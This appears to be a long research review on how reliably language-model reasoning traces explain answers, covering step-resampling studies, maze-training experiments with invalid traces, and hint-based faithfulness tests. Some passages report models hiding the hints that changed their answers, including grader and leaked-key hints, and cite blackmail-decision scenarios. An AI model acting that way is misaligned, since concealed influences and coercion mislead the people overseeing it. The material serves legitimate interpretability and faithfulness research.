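Some of the improvement came from changing how the models took the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% under a setup that discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that changing two settings tripled the company's scores. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such general settings as fair if they were available to all users and not designed for the benchmark.

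ARC Prize's later *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares one model's scores in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, OpenAI's system also preserves the hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. At high reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other, so most of its failures in the standard setup were avoidable without changing the model.

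A model may write down a false theory of a game because it has lost its earlier reasoning or because it never understood the game. The trace alone might not show which. Only comparing the setups can show how often lost reasoning is the cause.

Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% depended on the setup with preserved reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is also a different task from SPaRC, so a near-perfect score on one does not show how a model would do on the other.

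## Did the wrong step cause the wrong answer?

Changing a task can show why a model fails across many attempts, but not whether a particular step caused a particular wrong answer. To test that, researchers resample the trace by generating rollouts from different points in it and comparing them.

### Before and after a step

1. Choose an outcome to count, such as a correct final answer.
2. Cut the trace just before the step and run many rollouts from there. The share that reach the outcome is an estimate of the value, V.
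3. Cut the trace just after the step and do the same. This share is an estimate of Q, the value once the model has written the step.
4. Subtract to get the step's importance: A = Q − V.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, apply this to a model's work on a competition geometry problem. At one point the model writes "maybe I made an error in the problem setup". Eighty-five steps later it writes "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first self-check leaves the probability of the final answer, which is correct, unchanged. The second leads the model to a sign error in the position of one point, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%:

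A = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

Du and colleagues say that the two steps look equally important from the text alone. This slightly overstates it, because the second step gives a place to look. But a model can be just as specific about the wrong place, and a reader would have to check the geometry to know whether the place is right.

A step's effect can be measured on the chance of reaching the correct answer or on the chance of reaching the answer the original trace gave. The two measures are the same when the trace ended correctly. When it ended wrongly, a step that moves the model from one wrong answer to another can make the original answer much more likely without changing the chance of a correct one.

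### How often does a single step matter?

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics sets, ranging from grade-school to competition level. They collected ten responses per problem from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They turned thinking mode off, so the models wrote out steps but not long reasoning traces. For three of the sets, they also ran the smallest model with thinking mode on.

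They cut the responses at blank lines and ran 50 rollouts from each cut. A step was "consequential" if it changed the probability of the response's own final answer by more than 0.1.

Fifty rollouts are too few to detect such a change at a single step. Comparing 50 rollouts with 50 others reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more in the worst case, and detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per cut. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighboring steps, assuming that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, so a level stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts. They labeled a step only if they were at least 95% sure that the jump exceeded 0.1 and could place it at exactly that step.

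As a check, they split the rollouts in half and labeled steps using only one half. Between 97% and 99% of those steps also passed in the other half. When they tested every step separately instead, only 10% to 36% did.

Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of steps for the smallest model with thinking off and about 0.5% with thinking on. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the method detects only about half of all jumps of 0.15.

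With thinking on, 59% of wrong responses approached their answer gradually, with no single step contributing as much as half of the rise in that answer's probability, while 24% reached it in one sudden jump. Most of these failures may therefore have no single step that caused the wrong answer, though the figures come from one very small model.

### Can a reader pick out the steps that matter?

Du and colleagues next had model judges rate the importance of each step, given the problem, the correct answer and the whole response. They also trained language models, called critics, to predict the rollout results from the same text.

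The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. It is roughly the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs for flagging. Flagging at random would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. Du and colleagues estimated this noise ceiling at about 0.6 by using half the rollouts to predict labels from the other half.

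The best untrained judge scored 0.065. The critics did much better, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| Trained critics | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Consequential steps among the top 0.5% flagged | 55–60% | 8–16% |

People usually read a trace because its answer was wrong, and this result may be less useful for finding the error than it looks. The critics were predicting which steps led to the answer the model gave, and in wrong responses, the steps most likely to be consequential were the ones that stated a final answer. A critic can therefore score well by flagging where the wrong answer first appears, which may be long after the mistake that produced it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

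A repeat of the test measured importance toward the correct answer, which is closer to what a diagnosis needs. In that version, the critics did at least as well on right answers as on wrong ones, relative to chance, and their overall scores fell to between 0.028 and 0.092. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that a reader can find the step that made an answer wrong.

The poor results on right answers are also a problem for diagnosis, because researchers need successful traces for comparison. If researchers can't tell from the text which steps mattered in those traces, they will have to run rollouts for them as well.

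### Replacing a step instead of continuing from it

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure importance differently. They compare rollouts that follow a sentence with rollouts in which the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point. A program decides whether two sentences differ enough by comparing their embeddings. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of final answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

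importance = Σ p′(a) × log(p′(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a after the original sentence, and p′(a) is its probability after a different one. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. A large value shows that the answers changed, but not whether they got better or worse.

In their main experiment, Bogdan and colleagues used 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, one right and one wrong for each of ten mathematics problems, and ran 100 rollouts for each sentence. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked influenced the answer more than sentences that calculated something. This could mean that planning errors do more damage than arithmetic errors, but the study did not compare kinds of error.

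In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of rollouts that end correctly falls. In sentence 13, the model starts to convert the number to decimal, and accuracy rises sharply. It gets 419,430, calculates that this takes 19 bits, identifies the conflict with its earlier result and eventually explains it. A search for the first error would stop at the 20-bit claim, which lowered the chance of success but did not determine the final answer.

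#### Two measures, two questions

Continuation asks whether a step changed where the model was already heading. Replacement asks what would have happened if the model had written something else. Du and colleagues prove how the two are related when both use a simple difference in probability. Let p be the probability that the model writes the step at that point, and let R be the value after any other step. V is then an average of the two possibilities:

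V = pQ + (1 − p)R

Subtracting this from Q gives:

Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − R)

In the 3×3 maze described earlier, 60% of rollouts failed after the move into the wall, compared with 20% after the legal move. The table shows how the illegal move's importance for failure depends on how often the model makes it.

| Chance that the model moves into the wall | Failures before the move | Importance by continuation | Importance by replacement |
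|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 59.6% | 0.004 | 0.40 |

When importance is measured by continuation, a mistake that the model almost always makes has almost no importance, even if it triples the failure rate. In Checker Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found hard steps where a model kept making the same mistake, and these steps could look harmless by this measure. Du and colleagues defend the measure because such a step adds no new information about which answer the model will reach. That is true, but someone trying to fix the model needs to know how much the mistake raises the failure rate.

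Replacing a wrong step can measure how much it hurt the answer, but this requires rollouts in which the model does something else. If the model moves into the wall 99% of the time, only about one in 100 rollouts will contain an alternative. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten alternatives.

A researcher could write the legal move by hand. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested such edits in scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces changed the decision only a little, while sentences sampled from the model at the same point had much larger effects. A handwritten correction that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the error was harmless. The problem may be smaller in a maze, where a legal move looks much like an illegal one.

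Removed content can also come back. A model that has been steered to (2,0) might return to (1,0) and try the wall anyway. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to intervene to keep an idea out of the trace, and call this number the idea's resilience. They then measure importance using only the rollouts in which the idea never returns. Those rollouts may differ from the rest in other ways, which could explain some of the measured effect.

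### Does the damage happen at the error?

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) resampled at every token to find where the chance of success suddenly drops. In one trace, Llama 3.1 8B factors 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, with a 7 where there should be a 3. Its chance of success collapses at the wrong 7, and it answers 22 instead of 25.

They then took wrong traces that contained such a drop and ran new rollouts from just before and just after the token where the first drop occurred. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems, 60% of rollouts from before the token succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. This is direct evidence that a single token can greatly reduce the model's chance of success.

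A model's chance of reaching the correct answer can drop somewhere other than at a visible mistake. In a trace by Qwen3-4B, the chance drops from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. Neither token is where the model miscalculates a value as 443. The chance recovers to 80% after the model writes "But wait" and starts to correct itself. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) also reports that the tokens after which no rollout succeeded often differed from those people had marked as errors.

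Some of the drops that Ko and colleagues report cannot be real. They call a drop "deterministic" if the model gave the token a probability above 99%. Nearly all rollouts from before such a token pass through it, so the success rates before and after can differ by at most one percentage point. The measured drops were at least 18 points, so they must be almost entirely sampling noise. Deterministic drops make up 9% to 48% of the total, depending on the model. With 64 rollouts per token and a separate test at every token, some false alarms are inevitable. The comparison of 60% with 23% used new rollouts, so it does not have this problem.

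#### Going back to the last correct step

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, started from the errors instead. They used Gemini 3 Pro, with some human checking, to mark the wrong steps in competition mathematics traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1. Over 85% of the places where an invalid step followed a valid one were in the first 30% of the trace. They then had the R1 model continue several times from the last valid step. In more than 20% of failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer.

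They conclude that many failures come from a bad choice at that point rather than missing knowledge. The test cannot establish this without rollouts from after the error. If a model has a 10% chance of success both before and after a mistake, it will sometimes succeed when restarted from before the mistake, even though the mistake made no difference. In most of the failed traces, going back to before the error produced no right answers. Correcting the first error may not be enough if the model is likely to make another.

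*HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step that can be replaced so that the resampled trace succeeds. Taken literally, this definition often picks too early a step. If a model solves a problem half the time, some replacement for its first step will probably lead to a right answer, so the first step counts as the root cause of every failure.

### Repairs, cuts and costs

Rollouts from just after an error include any repairs that the model would normally make. Of the traces in which Ko and colleagues found a drop, 32.4% still ended correctly. An error can therefore have low importance because the model usually corrects it, yet the wrong value may still have gone straight into the answer in a trace where the model didn't. Importance measures how much a step raised the risk of failure, not whether it caused the failure in a particular trace.

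The result also depends on where the researcher cuts the trace. When two neighboring steps are merged, the importance by continuation of the new step is the sum of theirs. Suppose that a move into a wall lowers the chance of success from 70% to 40%, and the next sentence, "wait, that's a wall", restores it to 70%. Cutting the trace into sentences gives the move an importance of −0.3 and the correction +0.3, while cutting it into paragraphs combines them into a single step with an importance of zero.

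Dividing a response into smaller pieces takes more compute. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours of GPU time on 1,610 responses, or about two and a half hours each, for models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search that takes less compute because it divides a response into segments and keeps subdividing only those across which the chance of success changes. This search can miss a fall and recovery in the chance of success within a single segment, as happened in the trace about the base-16 number.

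### From mathematics to puzzles

All these error measurements come from mathematics. No published study seems to have resampled maze or logic-puzzle traces step by step to see which errors change the answer. Pushkin and Abbé repeated single steps of Tower of Hanoi many times, but measured whether the next move was right, not how an error affected the final result.

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study on logic puzzles. It cut reasoning traces for ZebraLogic's grid puzzles into ten parts and gave longer and longer portions to weaker models. When these models could continue reasoning, they first got the answer right after seeing an average of 37.7% of the answer's components. When they had to answer at once, they needed 82.8%. The partial text evidently helped them reason. But a different model wrote the continuations, so the results don't show what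 the original model would have done. *SCAN* (2025) similarly points out that grading a step with rollouts measures whether the model completing the trace can reach the answer, not whether the step is correct.

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzle-solving errors without resampling. A language model translates each step of a trace into a standard form, and a program tracks what the trace has established so far. The program can then flag a deduction that the earlier results do not allow, or an approach that the reasoning model drops although it could still work. The traces came from Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines numbers to make 24.

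The table compares traces with and without each fault, adjusting for length and task. An odds ratio of 1 means the fault is not associated with wrong answers.

| Fault in the trace | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Deduces something that earlier results do not allow | 2.90 |
| Checks a result and reaches a false verdict | 1.70 |
| Abandons a line that could still work | 1.07 |
| Derives the same result again | 0.98 |
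| Rejects a line that could still work, for a false reason | 0.87 |

An odds ratio of 2.90 would correspond, for example, to a rise in the failure rate from 25% to 49%. Abandoning a good line of reasoning mostly just made the model use more tokens, though it looks like a serious mistake to a reader.

These are associations, and they may arise because difficult puzzles produce both more false deductions and more wrong answers, even among traces of equal length. Li and colleagues have better evidence. The chain of steps leading to the answer contained a false deduction for most wrong answers but few right ones. This shows that the written argument for most wrong answers rests on an error, though the model might have failed without that error.

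Rollouts could test whether the wrong step caused the wrong answer. Puzzles would need relatively few of them, because a simulator or solver can locate the first illegal move or false deduction, so a researcher would need rollouts from only two points. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per point, or fewer than 800 per trace. Running 50 rollouts at every step of a 300-step trace would take 15,000.

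## Can a model reach the right answer through an invalid trace?

A model can take a wrong step and still reach the correct answer, as the 3×3 maze showed. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark in which models reason about a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to that text still reached the correct answer. In some, the model relied on a fact it had memorized, and in others it corrected itself later.

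To test whether a trace must be valid for writing it to help a model, researchers have trained small models on the written records of a maze-solving search algorithm, which a program can check line by line. They trained some models on correct records and others on records from a different maze than the one in the problem.

### How A* search becomes a trace

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding a shortest route. It keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. For each cell n, it calculates a score:

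f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is an estimate of the steps still to go. On a grid, the usual estimate is the Manhattan distance, which is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls:

h(n) = |x of n − x of goal| + |y of n − y of goal|

In each iteration, A* takes the cell with the lowest f from the open list, moves it to the closed list, and adds its accessible neighbors to the open list. When it moves the goal to the closed list, it traces the route back to the start. The route is always a shortest one because the Manhattan distance never overestimates the steps remaining.

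In the 3×3 maze with its wall at (1,1) and its goal at (2,2), the search starts at (0,0). Every open cell then has f = 4, so the order in which A* explores them depends only on how the program breaks ties. If the search started at (1,0) instead, moving right would give f = 1 + 2 = 3 and moving left would give f = 1 + 4 = 5, so A* would explore the right side first.

In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) wrote such searches out as text to train models on. A "create" line adds a cell to the open list, and a "close" line moves it to the closed list. Each line gives the cell's x and y, then its g and h values, each prefixed with the letter c. The finished route, called the plan, comes after the last line.

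A checker can read these lines in order and keep the two lists itself. Here it examines a faulty trace for the 3×3 maze:

| Line | Open list afterward | Closed list afterward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c4 | (0,0) | empty | valid |
| close 0 0 c0 c4 | empty | (0,0) | valid |
| create 1 0 c1 c3 | (1,0) | (0,0) | valid |
| create 0 1 c1 c3 | (1,0), (0,1) | (0,0) | valid |
| close 1 0 c1 c3 | (0,1) | (0,0), (1,0) | valid |
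| create 1 1 c2 c2 | | | error: (1,1) is a wall |

A correct trace would have "create 2 0 c2 c2" as its sixth line.

Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, built a checker of this kind. (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026) published the revised study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.) It reports the first error it meets, in one of seven classes:

| Error class | Fault |
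|---|---|
| Parsing error | The line is not a well-formed "create" or "close". |
| Wall exploration | The line names a wall cell. |
| Invalid neighbor | The line creates a cell that is not next to the last closed one. |
| Already closed | The line acts on a cell that is already on the closed list. |
| Not in open list | The line closes a cell that is not on the open list. |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends without closing the goal. |
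| Trace–plan mismatch | The plan differs from the route that the trace found. |

Under this standard, one bad line among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid. But no error class covers closing a cell that doesn't have the lowest f, so a trace can pass without following A* exactly.

### Correct plans after invalid traces

Stechly and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, so the models had never seen ordinary language. The main training set had 500,000 loop-free mazes of 30×30 cells, each followed by its A* trace and plan. A plan counted as correct if it was legal and reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

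On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, 79.9% of the plans were correct, and 97.7% of those had a valid trace. The model therefore gave a correct plan after an invalid trace in about 18 of the 1,000 mazes. A second model, trained on grids with randomly scattered walls, did this more often. On grids of that kind, only 81.1% of its correct plans had valid traces.

In a separate test that varied the difficulty, the model learned from 50,000 mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, then solved mazes that needed shorter or longer traces.

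| Length of the A* trace | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 tokens (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Small errors over many steps would explain some of this decline, but less than half. If the traces averaged about 2,250 tokens in the training range and 4,250 in the hardest group, a constant error rate would leave about 78% of the hardest group valid. The observed 51.8% is imprecise because it comes from only 81 correct plans, but it is well below 78%.

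Stechly and colleagues conclude that the model picked up the style of the algorithm without its underlying mechanism. (They also found that trace length in these models was a poor guide to a maze's difficulty.)

Someone diagnosing a wrong plan may find no illegal step in its trace. Across five kinds of maze, 8.2% of the main model's responses had a trace–plan mismatch, meaning that the search obeyed the rules but the plan did not match it. Only about 2% of all responses combined a correct plan with an invalid trace, so most of the mismatched plans must have been wrong.

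### Traces from the wrong maze

In the study's best-known experiment, Stechly and colleagues shuffled the traces among the problems, so that each training example had a maze, its correct plan, and the A* trace of an unrelated maze. The table shows the share of correct plans on four kinds of test maze. "Caves" are open chambers joined by looping passages.

| Training mazes | Training text | Loop-free | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
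|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Plans only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Their traces usually failed the checker because they began by closing a cell that was not the start or explored a wall. The models wrote out a search of some other maze and then gave a correct plan for the one in the prompt. When Stechly and colleagues repeated the training from different random weights, the models trained on swapped traces again did better in caves, with 87.8% against 66.3% for those trained on correct traces.

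The information in these plans must have come from the maze description, because the trace had none about that maze. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found that small models trained on mazes form an internal map of which cells connect, and a model with such a map could work on a route without writing it down. In the same study, changing features of the map changed the models' behavior, so the models were using it.

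Extra tokens give a model more computation before it has to commit to a plan, whatever their content, which may be why an irrelevant trace does better than no trace. Stechly and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy dipped, and it recovered when they swapped them all. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), flawed traces can also be useful in training because a trace with a wrong final answer may still contain many correct steps. That cannot explain much here, since a swapped trace has hardly any steps that are correct for its maze.

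The 10.0% for plans alone may partly reflect how hard it is to learn from plans alone with this much training. Lehnert and colleagues found that models trained only on plans did far worse than trace-trained models with little data, but eventually caught up with the weakest of them. Stechly and colleagues report no plans-only result to compare with the models trained on random walls, so the gap between 95.4% and 62.1% could mean either that swapped traces helped or that correct ones hurt.

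### Rewarding only the plan

Stechly and colleagues then gave these models reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans. The model trained on random walls and correct traces improved on loop-free mazes from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. In numbers per 1,000 mazes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan, valid trace | 363 | 332 |
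| Correct plan, invalid trace | 45 | 305 |

The whole gain came from correct plans with invalid traces. The commonest new fault was closing cells that were not on the open list.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. The model trained on loop-free mazes improved its accuracy on those mazes from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its trace validity rose from 97.1% to 98.2%. Its counterpart with swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy with no valid traces. Since the reward doesn't depend on the trace, validity can rise or fall during training, and a model that usually answers correctly may still produce invalid traces.

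### Does a model trained on correct traces ignore them?

The swapped traces show that a model can gain accuracy from text that is invalid from beginning to end. They don't show that a model trained on correct traces also finds its plans without using them. Relying on the trace would have helped that model, because the plan can be read off a correct trace, but it would have hurt the model trained on swapped traces, which contain no information about the plan. The two models may therefore have reached similar scores by different means.

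*Beyond Semantics* does not include a direct test, which would involve interrupting a model trained on correct traces, changing a line of its search, and checking whether the plan changes.

The best evidence so far comes from a follow-up to the maze study, co-written by that study's senior author, Subbarao Kambhampati. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 million parameters on generated school math word problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on harder ones. A program can check every line because the quantities each step should use are known. Arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16, and a model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

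| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped traces | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Swapped traces did worse here than no trace. The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems, and at 15 operations the model was already close to the score for always answering zero. Only the models whose traces contained at least some of the real derivation could solve long problems. A trace can also be invalid and still contain much of the useful content. The scrambled-trace models wrote a jumble of the right words and numbers followed by a readable ending, and the checker rejected every one of their traces.

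Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped traces worked in the mazes because the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same size, while the harder mathematics problems required a longer series of dependent steps. This fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues that a long enough computation has to pass through the written text. However, the explanation came after the results, and nobody seems to have tested it by giving swapped-trace models much larger mazes.

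#### How an answer survives a wrong step

Even the model trained on correct traces often wrote invalid ones on hard problems. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of its 2,376 correct answers (31.6%) had an invalid trace, compared with 0.5% on problems with 15 operations.

About half of the 750 traces failed because of their form, mostly because the checker couldn't parse them. In 377 others, a step used the wrong quantity, and Puduppully and colleagues worked out how the answer survived:

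| What happened to the mistake | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or gave the same result | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value fed into the answer, which came out right anyway | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

In one problem, for example, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. If a step that should add the number of glands to another organ count used the number of manatees instead, the step would be invalid, but the sum would be the same.

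We would expect this pattern if the answer followed from the written steps. If the model had found its answers without using the trace, many correct answers would have come after mistakes that, taken literally, led to a different number. There were almost none of these among the 377. The pattern doesn't prove that the model used its text, since it could in principle have computed the answer first and then written steps that led to it, but it makes it less likely that the model ignored the trace.

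Validity was also a good predictor of a correct answer. At 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. Although a correct answer became weaker evidence of a valid trace as the problems got harder, an invalid trace remained a strong sign of a wrong answer.

### Do larger, pretrained models behave in the same way?

Stechly and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3 8B, a model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. They trained it further on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences.

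| Further training | Loop-free | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Plans only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

In these preliminary results, training on plans alone gave as large a gain as training on swapped traces, or a larger one, on all three kinds of maze, so the swapped traces added nothing. Stechly and colleagues describe the results as a sign that their findings can generalize, but they cite the large gain from swapped traces over the untrained model, which is the wrong comparison. Correct traces did help in long corridors, where they raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every correct plan there had a valid trace. Stechly and colleagues also suggest that the model may have seen mazes before and only needed to learn the answer format.

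The published example of an English trace is also odd because it runs backward, with the goal and the route's length, 16 steps, on the first line and the start on the last. If the training data had the same order, the model would have had to work out the length of the route before writing any of the search. Even a valid trace could then be a poor account of how the model found its plan.

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) planted errors in worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then fine-tuned a pretrained one-billion-parameter model on them. When every solution was corrupted, accuracy after fine-tuning averaged 13.8%, compared with 43.6% when the solutions were correct. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 60% in both cases. These scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. The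 lower 13.8% score can't be attributed to bad traces alone, because the average includes training sets with correct traces and wrong answers.

In the most striking version, the model first trained on only eight short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning it reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when it started from correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that the first stage teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. If they are right, the final model may well have been writing sound steps. The result therefore shows that a model can recover from invalid training text, but not that it can reach right answers through invalid traces.

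### The argument against reading traces as thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues use the maze results to argue more broadly that the readable meaning of intermediate tokens may be a coincidence, left over from human explanations in the training data, and that nobody should rely on it to judge an answer. They argue that the tokens don't need an interpretable meaning, but they don't deny that the tokens can have one or that they help.

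As an alternative, they propose that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. For a given task, some extra text makes a correct solution more likely:

P(correct solution | task + extra text) > P(correct solution | task)

Training teaches the model to produce such text for itself, and the inequality doesn't require the text to be readable by a person. Its proposers call the idea speculative. It is also very broad, because a valid derivation would satisfy the inequality too. To support the idea over the ordinary view, an experiment would have to show that unreadable or irrelevant text works as well as a derivation, and in the mathematics study such text did not.

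They also cite studies on language closer to everyday use. Members of the group trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions and got better results from incorrect traces paired with correct answers than from correct traces. In another study, smaller models learned best from DeepSeek R1's long traces, which people rated as the least interpretable. A third found that showing people a trace, or a summary of one, made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. This finding matters even if traces are often accurate, because a reader who can't check the answer usually can't check the trace either.

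Their advice is to verify the solution rather than the trace. This is easy for a maze, since a simulator can test any plan. But the test can only show that a plan failed. Someone who wants to know why still needs the trace or other evidence about what the model did.

Critics of this position have said little in print about the maze experiments. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed critical papers from the summer of 2025 and called Apple's puzzle results wrong, blaming a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. His objection applies to claims about what models can't do. Kambhampati accepts that the newest models solve hard problems and disputes only the explanation, so better scores don't refute his position.

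A more relevant objection is that the evidence comes from small models. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially on smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest systems. Puduppully and colleagues say it is unwarranted to extrapolate directly from the models they studied to the strongest ones. They argue that researchers need to test separately whether the strongest models' traces are reliable on unfamiliar problems, and that correct answers and plausible text are not enough to establish this.

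## Does the trace report what the model computed?

A trace can be wrong and still be faithful. In the 3×3 maze, suppose a model treats the wall at (1,1) as an open cell, writes a route through it and gives that route as its answer. The trace contains an illegal move, but it may accurately report how the model chose its route. Another model might settle on the legal route before it writes anything and then write out a correct A* search. That trace is valid but unfaithful, because the model did not use the search to find the route.

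*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two properties. Two experts judged traces that four models produced for questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 605 | 185 |
| **Wrong answer** | 189 | 204 |

The experts considered 48% of the traces with wrong answers faithful, and 23% of the traces with correct answers unfaithful. But they judged from the text alone, looking for signs such as skipped steps or arguments that seemed designed to justify an answer chosen in advance. A skipped step may mean that the model did something it didn't report, or only that it wrote concisely. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so their labels are informed guesses. A firmer test requires an influence that the researcher controls.

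### Planting a hint

The usual way to get one is to plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to that option.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint's influence.

The share of these traces that mention it is the faithfulness rate.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before the first reasoning models. Their cues included an answer suggested by a supposed expert and a pattern in the position of the correct option. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written explanations did not mention the cues. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six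 kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size.

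The figures also depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4. The second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
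| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counts any trace that matches a pattern such as "professor believes". Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentions the professor, writes that it will work the problem out independently and then arrives at the professor's answer, the phrase search would count the trace but Claude should not.

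Young's 74.8% for R1 is almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. He suggests the gap may come from his more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. His design is also a source of error, because he asked each question only once with each hint, and any added text can change an answer. A model that switched at random from the right option to one of the three wrong ones would pick the hinted one a third of the time. The test would then count its trace as unfaithful, even though the hint had not led the model to that answer.

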